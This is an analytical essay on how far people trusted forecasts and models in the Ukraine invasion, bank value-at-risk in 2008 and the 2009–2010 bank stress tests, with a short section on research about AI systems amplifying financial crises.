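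Others blame the Russian plan. On a podcast described in a War on the Rocks article, Kofman and other specialists discussed how the plan had broken with Russian doctrine and lacked a single overall commander. Cohen and O'Brien reply that Russia's poor logistics and exposed armoured columns would have been problems under any plan. They may well be right, but Russia could still have taken the capital with a better plan.

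Renz thinks better analysis would not have fixed the forecast, because reliable data on morale and corruption are scarce, especially in Russia, and nobody knows how to combine such factors into a prediction. That is probably true of any precise forecast, but forecasters could easily have given a wider range. Rutland cites a finding by Richard Ned Lebow, of King's College London, that countries that started wars after 1945 lost 80% of them. This base rate is weak evidence of whether a capital will fall in the first week, since the United States took Baghdad quickly and then struggled for years. But it was a reason to distrust any forecast that the whole war would end in a fortnight.

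### Did the forecast hold back weapons?

Cohen and O'Brien also claim that pessimism restricted military aid before the invasion and made allies hesitate after it. Some analysts did recommend restraint. An essay in Foreign Policy on 21 January 2022 argued that the military balance was so lopsided that any help from Washington in the coming weeks would be "largely irrelevant". This argument depends on Ukraine's defeat being nearly certain. If Ukraine had even a one-in-five chance of holding out, extra missiles might have made a large difference in the cases where it did.

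The dated decisions only partly support the claim. In August 2017 an analyst argued in the New York Times against giving Ukraine American anti-tank missiles, but the United States supplied them the following year. In December 2021 it allocated another $200 million in aid. Lawmakers heard the bleakest forecast available at Milley's briefings in February, yet several complained, according to Fox News, that the administration had been slow to send anti-aircraft and rocket systems. Officials replied that a large shipment could give Russia an excuse to invade, a concern that would have applied however well they expected Ukraine to fight.

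Two days after the invasion, with Kyiv's prospects still looking poor, Washington approved a further $350 million. It did not send long-range rocket launchers until June 2022 or promise American tanks until January 2023. By then nobody expected Kyiv to fall within days, so that forecast cannot directly explain the delay. Cohen and O'Brien blame a lingering belief that Ukrainians could not operate advanced weapons. Rutland mentions the fear that Russia would capture the weapons, which rested partly on a forecast of defeat. Fear of escalation was a separate reason.

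Renz calls the claim about aid "difficult to verify", which seems fair. The forecast may have affected the kind of weapons sent more than the amount. Before the invasion, one analyst told a House of Commons committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight even with very capable weapons, and should get help to fight unconventionally instead. But Cohen and O'Brien do not link this advice to any particular decision.

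### How fast public forecasts moved

The experts seldom gave probabilities, but thousands of volunteers on forecasting websites did. Metaculus, one of the largest of these sites, combines its users' estimates into a single figure. Its *Ukraine Conflict* shows the estimated chance of an invasion in 2022 rising from 35% on 12 December to 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February and 89% shortly before the attack.

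The same crowd's forecasts about Kyiv were poor at first. The blogger Scott Alexander recorded the early estimates in *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) and followed them up in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

| Date | Metaculus estimate that Kyiv would fall by 1 April |
|---|---|
| 24 February | up to 90% |
| 28 February | 69% |
| 14 March | 14% |
| 21 March | 2% |

On 28 February the 72 hours had already passed, and forecasters still thought the city would probably fall. (Users of a smaller site, Manifold, were at 54%.) The estimate then dropped quickly, but part of the drop needed no news at all, because every day that Kyiv held left less time for it to fall. Suppose the city faces a constant daily risk λ. The chance that it falls within T days is

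1 − e^(−λT).

With 32 days left, a 69% chance implies a daily risk of about 3.7%. If that risk had stayed the same, the estimate on 14 March would have been 48%. The actual estimate was 14%, which implies a daily risk of about 0.8%, so forecasters had cut their estimate of the daily risk by more than three quarters in two weeks.

Alexander noticed that the Metaculus estimate fell almost every day, and suspected that forecasters were reacting too slowly or that old, high entries were keeping the average up. Old entries cannot fully explain the pattern, because a betting market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would stay in office moved in much the same way. In mid-March, *Ukraine 4 Prediction Market Movement Modeling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noted that a real-money market put the chance of Kyiv falling at 9% when Metaculus put it at 14%, and argued that Metaculus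 had been too high throughout.

Forecasters were slower to lower their estimate on a broader question, whether at least three of six big cities would fall by 1 June. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reports that the estimate was 71% on 28 February and 70% on 14 March, and did not reach 5% until 18 April. This delay is more reasonable because Russia was advancing much faster in the south than around Kyiv. Rutland reports that Russia held 27% of Ukraine at the peak of its advance.

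The crowd's first forecasts were about as wrong as the experts', probably because its forecasters were reading the experts. But the crowd gave a number and a date, so people using its forecasts could see how much to change their minds. An expert who had written that Russia could do almost anything had given no figure to revise.

### Did the first success lend credit to the second prediction?

People who had seen the American government correctly predict the invasion when many doubted it may have trusted it more about what would come next, though no study has tested this. The forecasting sites offer a hint. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander describes a big jump in the odds of invasion when Washington sharpened its warnings on 11 February, so forecasters were clearly giving weight to those warnings. The 90% forecast for Kyiv came on the day the warnings proved true, but Russian troops crossed the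 border that same day, which alone could explain it.

At least one official tried to use the first prediction to defend the second. When King challenged the intelligence agencies' record at the hearing in May, Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, replied that they had done "a great job" and pointed to their success in predicting what Russia would do.

Correctly predicting the invasion was little reason to trust a forecast of how the war would go. Satellites can photograph an army gathering at a border, but not its supply problems or its opponents' resolve. Alexander graded the pundits that February and found that those who were right about the invasion had often been wrong about the resistance, and vice versa. Edward Luttwak, who had warned Congress in 1991 that thousands of Americans would die, argued repeatedly that Ukraine would be very hard to conquer, but also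 insisted that Putin was no fool and so would not try. Renz notes that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also thought until January that a full invasion was unlikely because the harm to Russia would be too great.

Alexander's sample is small and informal, but the pattern makes sense if both camps assumed that Putin knew how strong his army was. They would then have expected him to attack if they thought he would win easily, but not if they thought the war would be hard. On that assumption, the invasion looked like evidence that Russia would win quickly, but Putin had overestimated his army, as the analysts had.

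## Bank risk models in the 2008 financial crisis

Unlike forecasters of wars, who can rarely test the same method twice, banks can compare their risk models with results every trading day, and by 2007 many had done so for about ten years. Yet according to many of these models, losses as large as those the banks suffered in 2007 and 2008 should almost never have happened. Regulators had already written the models into the rules on how much capital a bank must hold against losses.

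### How value-at-risk works

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank's 99% one-day VaR is $2 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, which is two or three days a year.

Suppose a bank holds shares worth $100 million. The simplest calculation has three steps.

1. Measure how much the portfolio's value usually moves. If the standard deviation of its daily returns over the past year was 1%, a typical move is about $1 million.
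2. Assume a shape for the distribution of returns. On a normal distribution, or bell curve, 1% of days fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average.
3. Multiply: 2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.

The 99% VaR doesn't limit how much a bank can lose on the worst 1% of days. If the bell curve is right, losses on those days average $2.67 million, only slightly more than the VaR. But market returns often have "fat tails", meaning extreme moves happen more often than the bell curve predicts. On one common fat-tailed curve with the same 1% volatility (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the 99% VaR is $2.65 million, close to the bell curve's figure. However, the loss exceeded on average one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years, is $3.7 million on the bell curve and $9.2 million on the fat-tailed one. A bank could therefore compare its 99% VaR with actual losses for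 years without learning which curve was right.

### How the models became law

J.P. Morgan developed value at risk (VaR) in the 1980s to measure its traders' risks and later gave the method away, according to the background note in *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (2010), the record of a House Committee on Science and Technology hearing.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, let banks use their own models to work out the capital they needed against trading losses. (Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.) Under the rule, described in the committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), banks had to calculate a 99% VaR daily from at least a year of data, assuming they could not exit their positions for ten days. They then had to hold capital equal to the higher of the previous day's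 VaR and three times the average of the last 60 days. Supervisors could raise the multiplier if backtesting showed that a bank's losses had exceeded its VaR too often. *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996), from the OCC, an American bank regulator, announced the matching US rule that September. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission extended similar rules to the largest investment banks.

For the $100 million portfolio, the ten-day VaR is about $7.4 million ($2.33 million times the square root of ten), so the bank would need about $22 million of capital, or three times the VaR. Halving the volatility would halve the required capital to about $11 million.

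The Basel Committee deferred to the models when it wrote this rule, though not blindly. Banks complained that a multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee replied by listing the models' weaknesses, including fat tails, sudden changes in volatility and exceptional events. Regulators therefore knew about the structural uncertainty twelve years before the crisis. But they allowed for it with a fixed multiple of the model's own output, so the safety margin shrank whenever markets were quiet.

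By 2007 banks had to hold very little capital against market risk. *The Turner Review*, which Britain's Financial Services Authority published in March 2009, reports that this requirement ranged from 0.1% to 1.1% of trading assets at four large banks. At one of them, trading assets were 57% of all assets but accounted for only 4% of required capital. At two of the banks, the requirement was 0.4% of trading assets. Even if all of that came from the VaR formula, these banks expected to lose more than about 0.04% of their trading assets on only one day in a hundred. Such a low figure is plausible only if most of a bank's positions offset one another and continue to do so in a crisis.

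### Losses that should almost never happen

Value-at-risk (VaR) measures indicated low risk in the spring of 2007. That August, David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, explained a 27% loss since January at one of the bank's hedge funds by saying that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) recounts his explanation and quotes a commentator's joke that such things should happen once in 100,000 years. The joke greatly overstates their expected frequency, because on a bell curve a move of about 5.4 standard deviations is already that rare. A single 25-standard-deviation loss should occur once in roughly 10¹³⁵ years.

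Financiers had blamed losses on extremely unlikely events before 2008. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former trader Nassim Taleb recalls hearing two partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, blame a "10 sigma" event, meaning one ten standard deviations from the average. He replies that such an event is evidence against the bell curve rather than of bad luck. Suppose someone thinks there is only a one in ten billion chance that returns follow a fat-tailed curve, on which a loss that large comes about once in 50 years, and otherwise expects them to follow a bell curve. After one such loss, they should put the odds at about a billion to one in favor of the fat-tailed curve, because the loss is so much less likely under the bell curve.

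The models also did badly in daily checks of losses against VaR, though not at every bank. Finger (2009), in *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus*, reports that the Swiss bank UBS lost more than its 99% VaR on 50 days in 2008, when two or three were expected. Bank of America exceeded its VaR on two days. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that VaR figures at a number of large banks had been highly conservative before the crisis. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR far too often and on days close together. Such a bank could have passed its tests for years by being too cautious on quiet days, and its good record would have been little evidence of how its model would perform in a panic.

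Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold slices of the bundles. The safest slices would lose money only if many of the underlying securities failed together. Suppose a bundle contains ten securities, each with a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more fail is about 1 in 16,000, but if they all fail together it is 1 in 20. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, concluded that the CDO models "proved tragically wrong" because the securities turned out to be highly correlated. Sound loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

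### Did bankers defer to the models, or hide behind them?

*The Turner Review* blames a "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". It argues that the maths was so complex that directors struggled to judge the risks their banks were taking, and that it made them wrongly confident that they could ignore simpler warning signs, such as rapid growth in lending.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said that banks and credit rating agencies had too often let models replace judgement. It also said that "risk management became risk justification". This second criticism is different, because a banker who looks for a model to support a risk they already want to take is not deferring to the model. The commission concluded that the crisis resulted from human action and inaction, not "computer models gone haywire".

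There is good evidence that some banks under-reported their risk. *Strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2016) found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported value-at-risk (VaR) substantially more often in the next quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. Weak banks had a motive to under-report because, under the Basel rule, a lower VaR meant they needed less capital. Begley and colleagues tested this explanation at a point in the rule where the benefit of under-reporting jumps, and the results supported it. Regulators were therefore deferring to figures from banks that gained by making them low, and the figures were least informative during system-wide stress, when regulators most needed them.

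Goldman Sachs is an example of a bank that used value at risk (VaR) without deferring to it. The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009) describes a three-hour meeting at which managers reviewed the firm's trading positions, VaR figures and other risk models, and discussed how the mortgage market "felt". They decided that it would probably get worse, and sold or hedged mortgage securities before the worst of the losses. This account relies on the recollection of David Viniar, then Goldman's chief financial officer, and losses at one of Goldman's hedge funds suggest that the firm was not equally careful everywhere.

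### How far accepted models disagree

A bank that distrusted its own model could have compared it with others. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) made such a comparison for 439 American financial firms, using share prices from January 1970 to December 2012. For each firm and day, they calculated a 99% VaR with six common methods, using 1,000 days of past data.

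| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Takes roughly the tenth-worst return of the last 1,000 days |
| Moving average | Measures volatility with equal weight on each day, then assumes a bell curve |
| Exponentially weighted moving average | Does the same with more weight on recent days |
| Normal GARCH | Estimates from the data how fast volatility rises after a shock and fades, then assumes a bell curve |
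| Student-t GARCH | Does the same with a fat-tailed curve |
| Extreme value theory | Fits a fat-tailed curve to the worst losses only |

They then divided the highest VaR estimate by the lowest to get the risk ratio, which averaged 2.26 across all firms and days. The median of the firms' highest ratios was 7.62. For 95% of firms the highest ratio was below 23.14, and the largest for any firm was 71.43.

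The ratio rose in market panics much more than in ordinary recessions:

| Period | S&P 500 share index | JP Morgan | AIG (insurer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974–2012 | 1.76 | 1.88 | 2.15 |
| Highest in the 1987 crash | 9.52 | 10.38 | 3.72 |
| Highest in the 1998 crisis | 4.73 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Highest in the 2001 recession | 2.02 | 2.31 | 2.80 |
| Highest in the 2007–09 recession | 6.74 | 6.90 | 13.89 |

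Danielsson and colleagues also compared the S&P 500's ratio with the VIX, an index of the volatility that traders expect. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.19. Past values of the VIX helped predict disagreement between the methods, but past disagreement did not help predict the VIX. In a test on 1,000 randomly weighted portfolios of large financial firms, the ratio was higher in every crisis than in the year before it, except for the 1990 recession. The increase was statistically significant for 1987, 1998 and 2008.

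A single bad day can produce much of this disagreement. Suppose daily volatility has been 1% for years, so the moving average and the exponentially weighted version both give a VaR of $2.33 million for the $100 million portfolio. Then the market falls 10% in a day. The moving average gives that day a weight of 0.1%, and its VaR rises to $2.44 million. The exponentially weighted version gives it a weight of 6%, and its VaR rises to $6.13 million. The risk ratio therefore increases from 1 to 2.5.

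A high ratio partly reflects that some methods react faster than others, and a bank need not treat all six as equally good. O'Brien and Szerszen found that GARCH models, which react to recent volatility, were the most accurate of their benchmarks in the crisis, and their failures did not cluster. The ratio also depends on the highest and lowest estimates, so one poor method can inflate it. But Danielsson and colleagues found that no method consistently gave the highest or lowest estimate, and a bank in 2006 did not yet have data from the crisis to show which would work best. A multiplier of three would cover the average gap between methods, but not the gaps in 1987 and 2008.

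### Why calm agreement misleads

Danielsson and colleagues suspect that risk models fail in crises for two main reasons. The first is that crises are rare. A typical rich country has a financial crisis about once every 43 years, but 1,000 trading days cover only about four years. Most models therefore rely on data that contain no crises. A bank should exceed its one-in-a-hundred-day loss two or three times a year, so a model can estimate that loss accurately without providing any useful information about a crisis.

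The daily volatility of JP Morgan's shares was 1.0% before the crisis, 5.2% during it and 2.1% afterwards. If returns followed a bell curve, a $100 million holding of the shares would have had a 99% VaR of $2.3 million before the crisis and $12.1 million during it. All six methods could have agreed on a figure near $2.3 million and all been about five times too low once the crisis began. Tripling that figure, as the Basel rule did, would still have left it too low. The methods also agreed partly because of how they were selected. They became standard because they performed well in normal times, and banks would probably have dropped any that gave wildly different answers then.

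The second reason is that market participants create much of the risk themselves, whereas standard models treat a crash as something that strikes the market from outside. Suppose a bank limits its VaR on the $100 million portfolio to $2.33 million. If volatility doubles to 2%, VaR also doubles, and the bank must sell half the portfolio to get back under its limit. If many banks have similar limits, they all sell at once, which pushes prices down and volatility up, and forces them to sell again. *Estimating Bank Trading Risk*, by O'Brien and Berkowitz, describes the same argument for calm periods, when low volatility encourages institutions to buy and so pushes prices up. On this view, measured risk can be lowest just as the real danger is building. Traders also have an incentive to take risks that the rules do not measure, so the danger may stay hidden until the losses occur.

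Finger describes a small example from May 2005. Many investors had bet that the prices of two related credit derivatives would keep moving together, as they usually had. Some outside event, probably the downgrading of Ford's and General Motors' debt, led a few investors to close their positions. This moved the prices apart and caused losses for the rest, who then closed theirs too. No model based on past prices could have predicted losses of that size, because the danger came from how many investors had made the same bet. Finger suggests that data on investors' positions might have revealed the danger.

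The success of the GARCH models does not refute either reason. The models adapted once the crisis had begun, which helps in setting the next day's trading limits but would not have helped a regulator who needed banks to raise capital in the spring of 2007.

### The case for the models

Finger worked for RiskMetrics, the firm that grew out of J.P. Morgan's method, so he had an interest in defending VaR. He argues that VaR is a tool for estimating what today's portfolio might lose over a day to a month, and that regulators misused it by basing capital rules on it. Danielsson and colleagues largely accept the first point. They write that failure in crises is "not necessarily all that important" for day-to-day risk management, the models' original purpose.

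Finger also challenges *The Turner Review*'s diagnosis. The review recommended that banks use much longer periods of data, so that a quiet year would not drive VaR down. But UBS had used five years of equally weighted data, and its model reacted too slowly when volatility rose. Bank of America had begun updating its data more often. Comparing two banks cannot prove that faster updating is better, but the comparison is consistent with the GARCH results. Finger thinks the worst underestimates came from models that left out important risks or represented them badly, for instance by treating a mortgage security like a corporate bond with the same credit rating. *Don't Blame Crisis on Risk Models*, an opinion piece in American Banker, similarly argues that the fault lay with people's expectations rather than the models, because no major bank or regulator had anticipated the fall in house prices.

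This is a good defence of VaR as a daily tool, for example for comparing two trading desks, but it also explains why the same number cannot determine how much capital a bank needs to survive a panic. A good short-term forecast should fall when markets are calm and jump when they are not. A capital rule with that property lets banks run down their capital before a crisis and forces them to find more in the middle of one. The argument is a much weaker defence of the banks and regulators who had relied on VaR for capital, since the Basel Committee had listed most of the relevant weaknesses in 1996.

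After the crisis, regulators mostly changed the models rather than relying on them less. *The Turner Review* called for banks to hold more capital against their trading, with stress tests of extreme losses alongside VaR. In 2013 the Basel Committee proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. It also proposed using overlapping ten-day periods of data and basing the result on the worst period on record. Danielsson and colleagues tested expected shortfall and overlapping periods together and found that they made the methods disagree more. For the S&P 500, the average risk ratio rose from 1.76 to 2.63, and its peak in the 2007–09 recession rose from 6.74 to 9.46. Most of the increase came from the overlapping periods, which count each extreme day ten times. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*,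 found that banks' VaR figures were again too conservative once the crisis had passed.

### AI and the next crisis

VaR only estimates risk, and a person or a rule determines the response. AI systems can also choose the response. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024, revised 2025) argues that this will make crises faster and more severe.

In their model, investors face a shock and must choose whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Running pays nothing. Staying costs *c* and brings in *b* if there is no crisis. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run reaches θ, which measures the system's resilience. People who try to run succeed only with probability *p*, because they are slow, while AI systems always succeed. If AI systems make up a share μ of investors, a crisis happens whenever θ is below

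θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose that *c* is half of *b* and that people who run have a 60% chance of getting out in time. Without AI, θ* is 0.3, so a crisis happens only if the system cannot survive 30% of investors running. If half the investors are AI systems, θ* rises to 0.4, and some markets that would have been safe become vulnerable. This result depends on AI systems being faster, and it would hold for any investors who could get out first. The scenario is hypothetical and includes no data on how large the effect would be.

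A further danger is that firms will use similar AI systems. Danielsson and Uthemann expect many firms to train their systems on much the same data and to buy them from a few suppliers. Firms whose systems interpret a shock in the same way are likely to sell together, as banks with similar VaR limits do. In a shorter policy paper, *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. They also think AI will smooth out small shocks while amplifying large ones. If so, markets will look safer than before between crises, and any risk model that learns from recent volatility will underestimate the danger even more.

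They expect AI to be least reliable in the crises where it matters most, for much the same reason as VaR. Each crisis differs from the last, and past data don't show how future politicians and central bankers will react. They still expect firms to come to trust AI on simple, repetitive tasks and then give it more important ones. They cite studies in which machine learning predicted financial crises well, but doubt that this extends to unprecedented ones.

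Danielsson and Uthemann mainly propose that central banks and regulators develop their own AI systems. These would question banks' systems directly about how they would react to a shock or a policy, add up the answers, and ask again. An official system trained on past crises would have the same gap in its data as a private one, but this questioning could reveal dangers that come from firms' reactions to one another, which past prices alone cannot show. It would work only if banks' systems answered truthfully, and the under-reporting of VaR is a reason to check their answers.

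They also want central banks to commit to lending automatically when market indicators pass set thresholds, because officials may not have time to meet. If AI systems can predict that help will come once prices fall by a certain amount, they have less reason to run. Such a rule would again commit officials to deference before a crisis, this time to an indicator and a threshold. That may be justified if waiting for a human decision would be worse, but a badly chosen threshold could commit public money to the wrong rescue before anyone noticed.

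Building the official systems may be the hardest part. In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a high-performing private system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and they suspect that most authorities could not afford to build one alone. They suggest working with domestic suppliers. If those suppliers also serve the banks, the regulator's system could miss the same risks as the systems it is supposed to check.

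## The bank stress tests of 2009 and 2010

By early 2009 few investors trusted what American banks said about their own risks. Tim Clark, a chief architect of the Federal Reserve's stress tests, recalls in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2019) that estimates of losses in the system ran from a few hundred billion dollars to two trillion. Losses at the top of that range would have wiped out the banks' entire capital. The government responded with another model, which regulators used to project what a deeper recession would do to each large bank. They published the results because they wanted investors to believe them. European regulators tried the same thing fourteen months later, with much less success.

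### How the American test worked

A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a specified economic downturn. The Federal Reserve published the method paper for the American test, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, on 24 April 2009. In outline, the test had five steps.

1. State a bad scenario. Professional forecasters expected unemployment to average 8.4% in 2009 and 8.8% in 2010. In the "more adverse" scenario it averaged 8.9% and then 10.3%, while house prices fell by 22% and then another 7%.
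2. Project losses. Regulators gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18–20% over two years for credit cards. A bank could depart from the range if it had evidence that its own loans were different.
3. Project income. This meant two years of earnings before losses, adjusted for any change in the reserves that the bank needed against bad loans.
4. Challenge the figures. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists compared the banks with one another and with their own models, then settled on their own estimates.
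5. Compare what is left with a target. At the end of 2010, each bank needed Tier 1 capital of 6% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. It also needed common equity of 4%. Common equity is ordinary shareholders' money, while Tier 1 also includes preferred shares.

KeyCorp, a regional bank in Ohio, started with $6.0 billion of common equity. In the adverse scenario it would lose $6.7 billion and bring in $2.1 billion, leaving $1.4 billion. Its target was 4% of $106.7 billion, or about $4.3 billion, so its shortfall would be about $2.9 billion. The official shortfall was $2.5 billion, and the figures differ because this calculation leaves out taxes, dividends and some accounting adjustments.

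The Federal Reserve published the results on 7 May in a second paper, also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). In the adverse scenario, the 19 largest banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, including 9.1% of the value of their loans. Ten of them would have needed another $185 billion of common equity at the end of 2008. Asset sales, share exchanges and better earnings since then had cut this to $75 billion. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the reduction, partly by exchanging preferred shares for common ones.

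The Federal Reserve labelled the estimates "not forecasts" and said there was a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be as high as the scenario assumed. By April it acknowledged that this chance had risen, because forecasters had become more pessimistic. But it gave no range for the losses that would follow if the scenario came true. It told Bank of America that it needed $33.9 billion, although nobody knew the bank's loans well enough to justify such a precise figure.

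### Did the model calm investors, or the guarantee?

Alongside the test, the Treasury promised capital to any of the banks that could not raise it privately. The recovery in confidence that followed therefore has two possible explanations. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2013), its chairman, Ben Bernanke, credited the test, calling it a critical turning point because it gave investors "credible information about prospective losses at banks". The other explanation is that the government's promise of capital reassured investors, and would have done so whatever the model showed.

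The best evidence comes from three economists at the New York Fed, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*. They estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with the financial sector, and treated any further movement over three trading days as a response to news. These are the averages for the 18 banks with listed shares:

| News in 2009 | Banks with a shortfall in May | Other banks |
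|---|---|---|
| Treasury announces the test and the capital promise, 10 February | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Treasury gives the terms, and Bernanke indicates that the test will not lead to nationalisation, 23–25 February | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Method paper, 24 April | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Results, 7 May | +12.8% | +3.1% |

The weak banks' shares rose most in late February, before the model had produced any results. This suggests that the guarantee mattered more than the model, although the vague promise of 10 February had not raised their shares. When the average is weighted by bank size, the gains are 16.8% in February and 10.1% in May, a smaller difference in the same direction.

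The gain in May is harder to attribute to the guarantee, since investors had known its terms for ten weeks. The shortfall of $75 billion was also good news, because analysts had expected $100–200 billion. Peristiani and colleagues found that investors had already worked out which banks would be short, but not by how much. They also found that the larger a bank's shortfall was relative to what investors expected, the worse the bank did. Relative to the other banks, the cost of insuring the weak banks' debt against default fell by 0.59 percentage points in May, compared with 0.29 to 0.45 in February.

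This is a small study, and some of its assumptions are shaky. It uses a bank's share gain in February to measure the shortfall that investors expected. It also bases "normal" share movements on the year to June 2007, when the weak banks were probably less sensitive to good news than they were by 2009. Both gains may therefore be overstated. A literature summary in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* cites several studies that found significant market reactions to American stress tests, and one by Neretina, Sahin and De Haan that found none on the day of release.

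Clark's account suggests that the model needed the guarantee in order to be believed. He says that the supervisors did not know what the test would show, and that without the Treasury's promise its credibility would have been "massively undermined". A regulator who announces that a bank is $34 billion short, when nobody has agreed to supply the money, may start a run on it. Investors know this, so they have reason to suspect that any reassuring result is a cover-up. The promise let the supervisors publish bad news safely. (It also gave the government a reason to prefer a small number, since it might have to pay.)

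GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that nine of the ten banks raised the capital without new public money, and that in November the Treasury closed the fund behind the guarantee without using it. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got $3.8 billion from a different public programme. But the guarantee may still have been necessary, since private investors may have bought shares only because they knew it was there. The evidence is against the claim that the model restored confidence by itself. More probably the guarantee came first and did more for the weak banks' shares, and investors then learned from the model how large the problem was.

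### The European test and the Irish banks

On 23 July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) published *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise*. The test covered 91 banks with 65% of the EU's banking assets. In the adverse scenario, the EU economy stagnated in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011, compared with growth of 1.0% and 1.7% in the benchmark scenario. Seven banks fell below the pass mark, with a combined shortfall of just €3.5 billion. They were Hypo Real Estate in Germany, the Agricultural Bank of Greece and five Spanish savings banks.

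Many critics thought the 2010 European test was too easy, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Bank Stress Tests Receive Mixed Response from Industry* (2010). Others were less critical, including an ING strategist who called the method "reasonably rigorous" in The Independent's *Seven European banks fail "worst-case" tests*. Judging by share prices, investors did not clearly reject the test either. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015) compared the tests held from 2009 to 2013 and found a significant negative reaction to only one European test, the next one in 2011.

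Events in Ireland then badly damaged the test's reputation. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland had both passed, though Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* listed Allied Irish among those that had passed only narrowly. In November Ireland accepted an international rescue of €85 billion, including up to €35 billion for the banks. In December the state took control of Allied Irish.

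CEBS's warning that its results were not forecasts does not excuse its failure to detect the Irish banks' weakness. The European economy grew in 2010, so the banks got into trouble when conditions across Europe as a whole were milder than in the scenario they had passed. The model left out much of what hurt them. Large depositors withdrew their money, and CEBS had not tested whether banks could survive that. Investors also doubted that the Irish state could pay its debts, and CEBS had excluded the possibility of a government default.

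### Why the European result was less convincing

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected two-year losses | $599 billion | €566 billion |
| Losses as a share of the banks' assets | about 6% | about 2% |
| Pass mark | 6% Tier 1 and 4% common equity | 6% Tier 1 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 of 19 | 7 of 91 |
| Final shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion |
| Who ran the test | Federal regulators jointly | National supervisors, coordinated by CEBS |
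| Capital for banks that fell short | The Treasury, on terms published beforehand | For each country to arrange |

The number of failures is a poor measure of how severe each test was. The Federal Reserve found "virtually no shortfall in overall Tier 1 capital", so hardly any American banks would have failed by the European standard either. Projected losses are a better measure, though a rough one, because the banks differed in their accounting and in the kinds of loans they held. As a share of assets, projected losses were about three times as large in the American test as in the European one.

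The test's most obvious weakness was its treatment of government bonds, because fear about government debt had made the test urgent. CEBS reduced the value of Greek bonds by 23.1%, Irish by 12.8% and German by 4.7%, but only for bonds in the banks' trading books. A bank that held €10 billion of Greek bonds and planned to trade only €1 billion of them would lose €0.23 billion in the test, compared with €2.31 billion if the reduction applied to all of them. Leaving out the other €9 billion is defensible if the bank will keep those bonds until they mature and Greece will repay them in full, but many investors doubted that Greece would.

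The banks' capital also included state support, which CEBS reported as €169.6 billion in the full results but €197 billion in the press release (CEBS, 2010). In both documents, the support was equivalent to 1.2 percentage points of the combined Tier 1 ratio, which fell to 9.2% in the adverse scenario and would have been about 8% without it. CEBS argued that the support should count because it would last well beyond the two years of the test. That was reasonable for a German bank, but less so for a bank whose government might soon need help itself.

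Ireland's experience also counts against the simplest version of the guarantee explanation. The Irish state had guaranteed most of its banks' debts since 2008, and by late 2010 this guarantee was one reason investors doubted the state's own finances. The American promise worked partly because investors did not seriously doubt that the Treasury could find the money.

Governance may also have mattered. Supervisors from 20 countries each tested their own banks, and although CEBS cross-checked their work, any of them might have hesitated to announce a large shortfall that their own government would have to fill. Candelon and Sy suggest that the way authorities govern a stress test can matter more to investors than its technical features, which is consistent with this contrast but does not prove that governance explains it.

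### What outsiders could check

The American method paper had little consistent effect on share prices, so explaining the procedure was apparently not enough. The results gave investors much more to use. For each bank, the Federal Reserve published its capital, its projected income and its losses in eight categories. Anyone could repeat the KeyCorp calculation, or substitute a higher figure for mortgage losses that looked too low. Outsiders could not reproduce everything, however. The same rough calculation gives Citigroup a shortfall of $73 billion, well below the official $93 billion.

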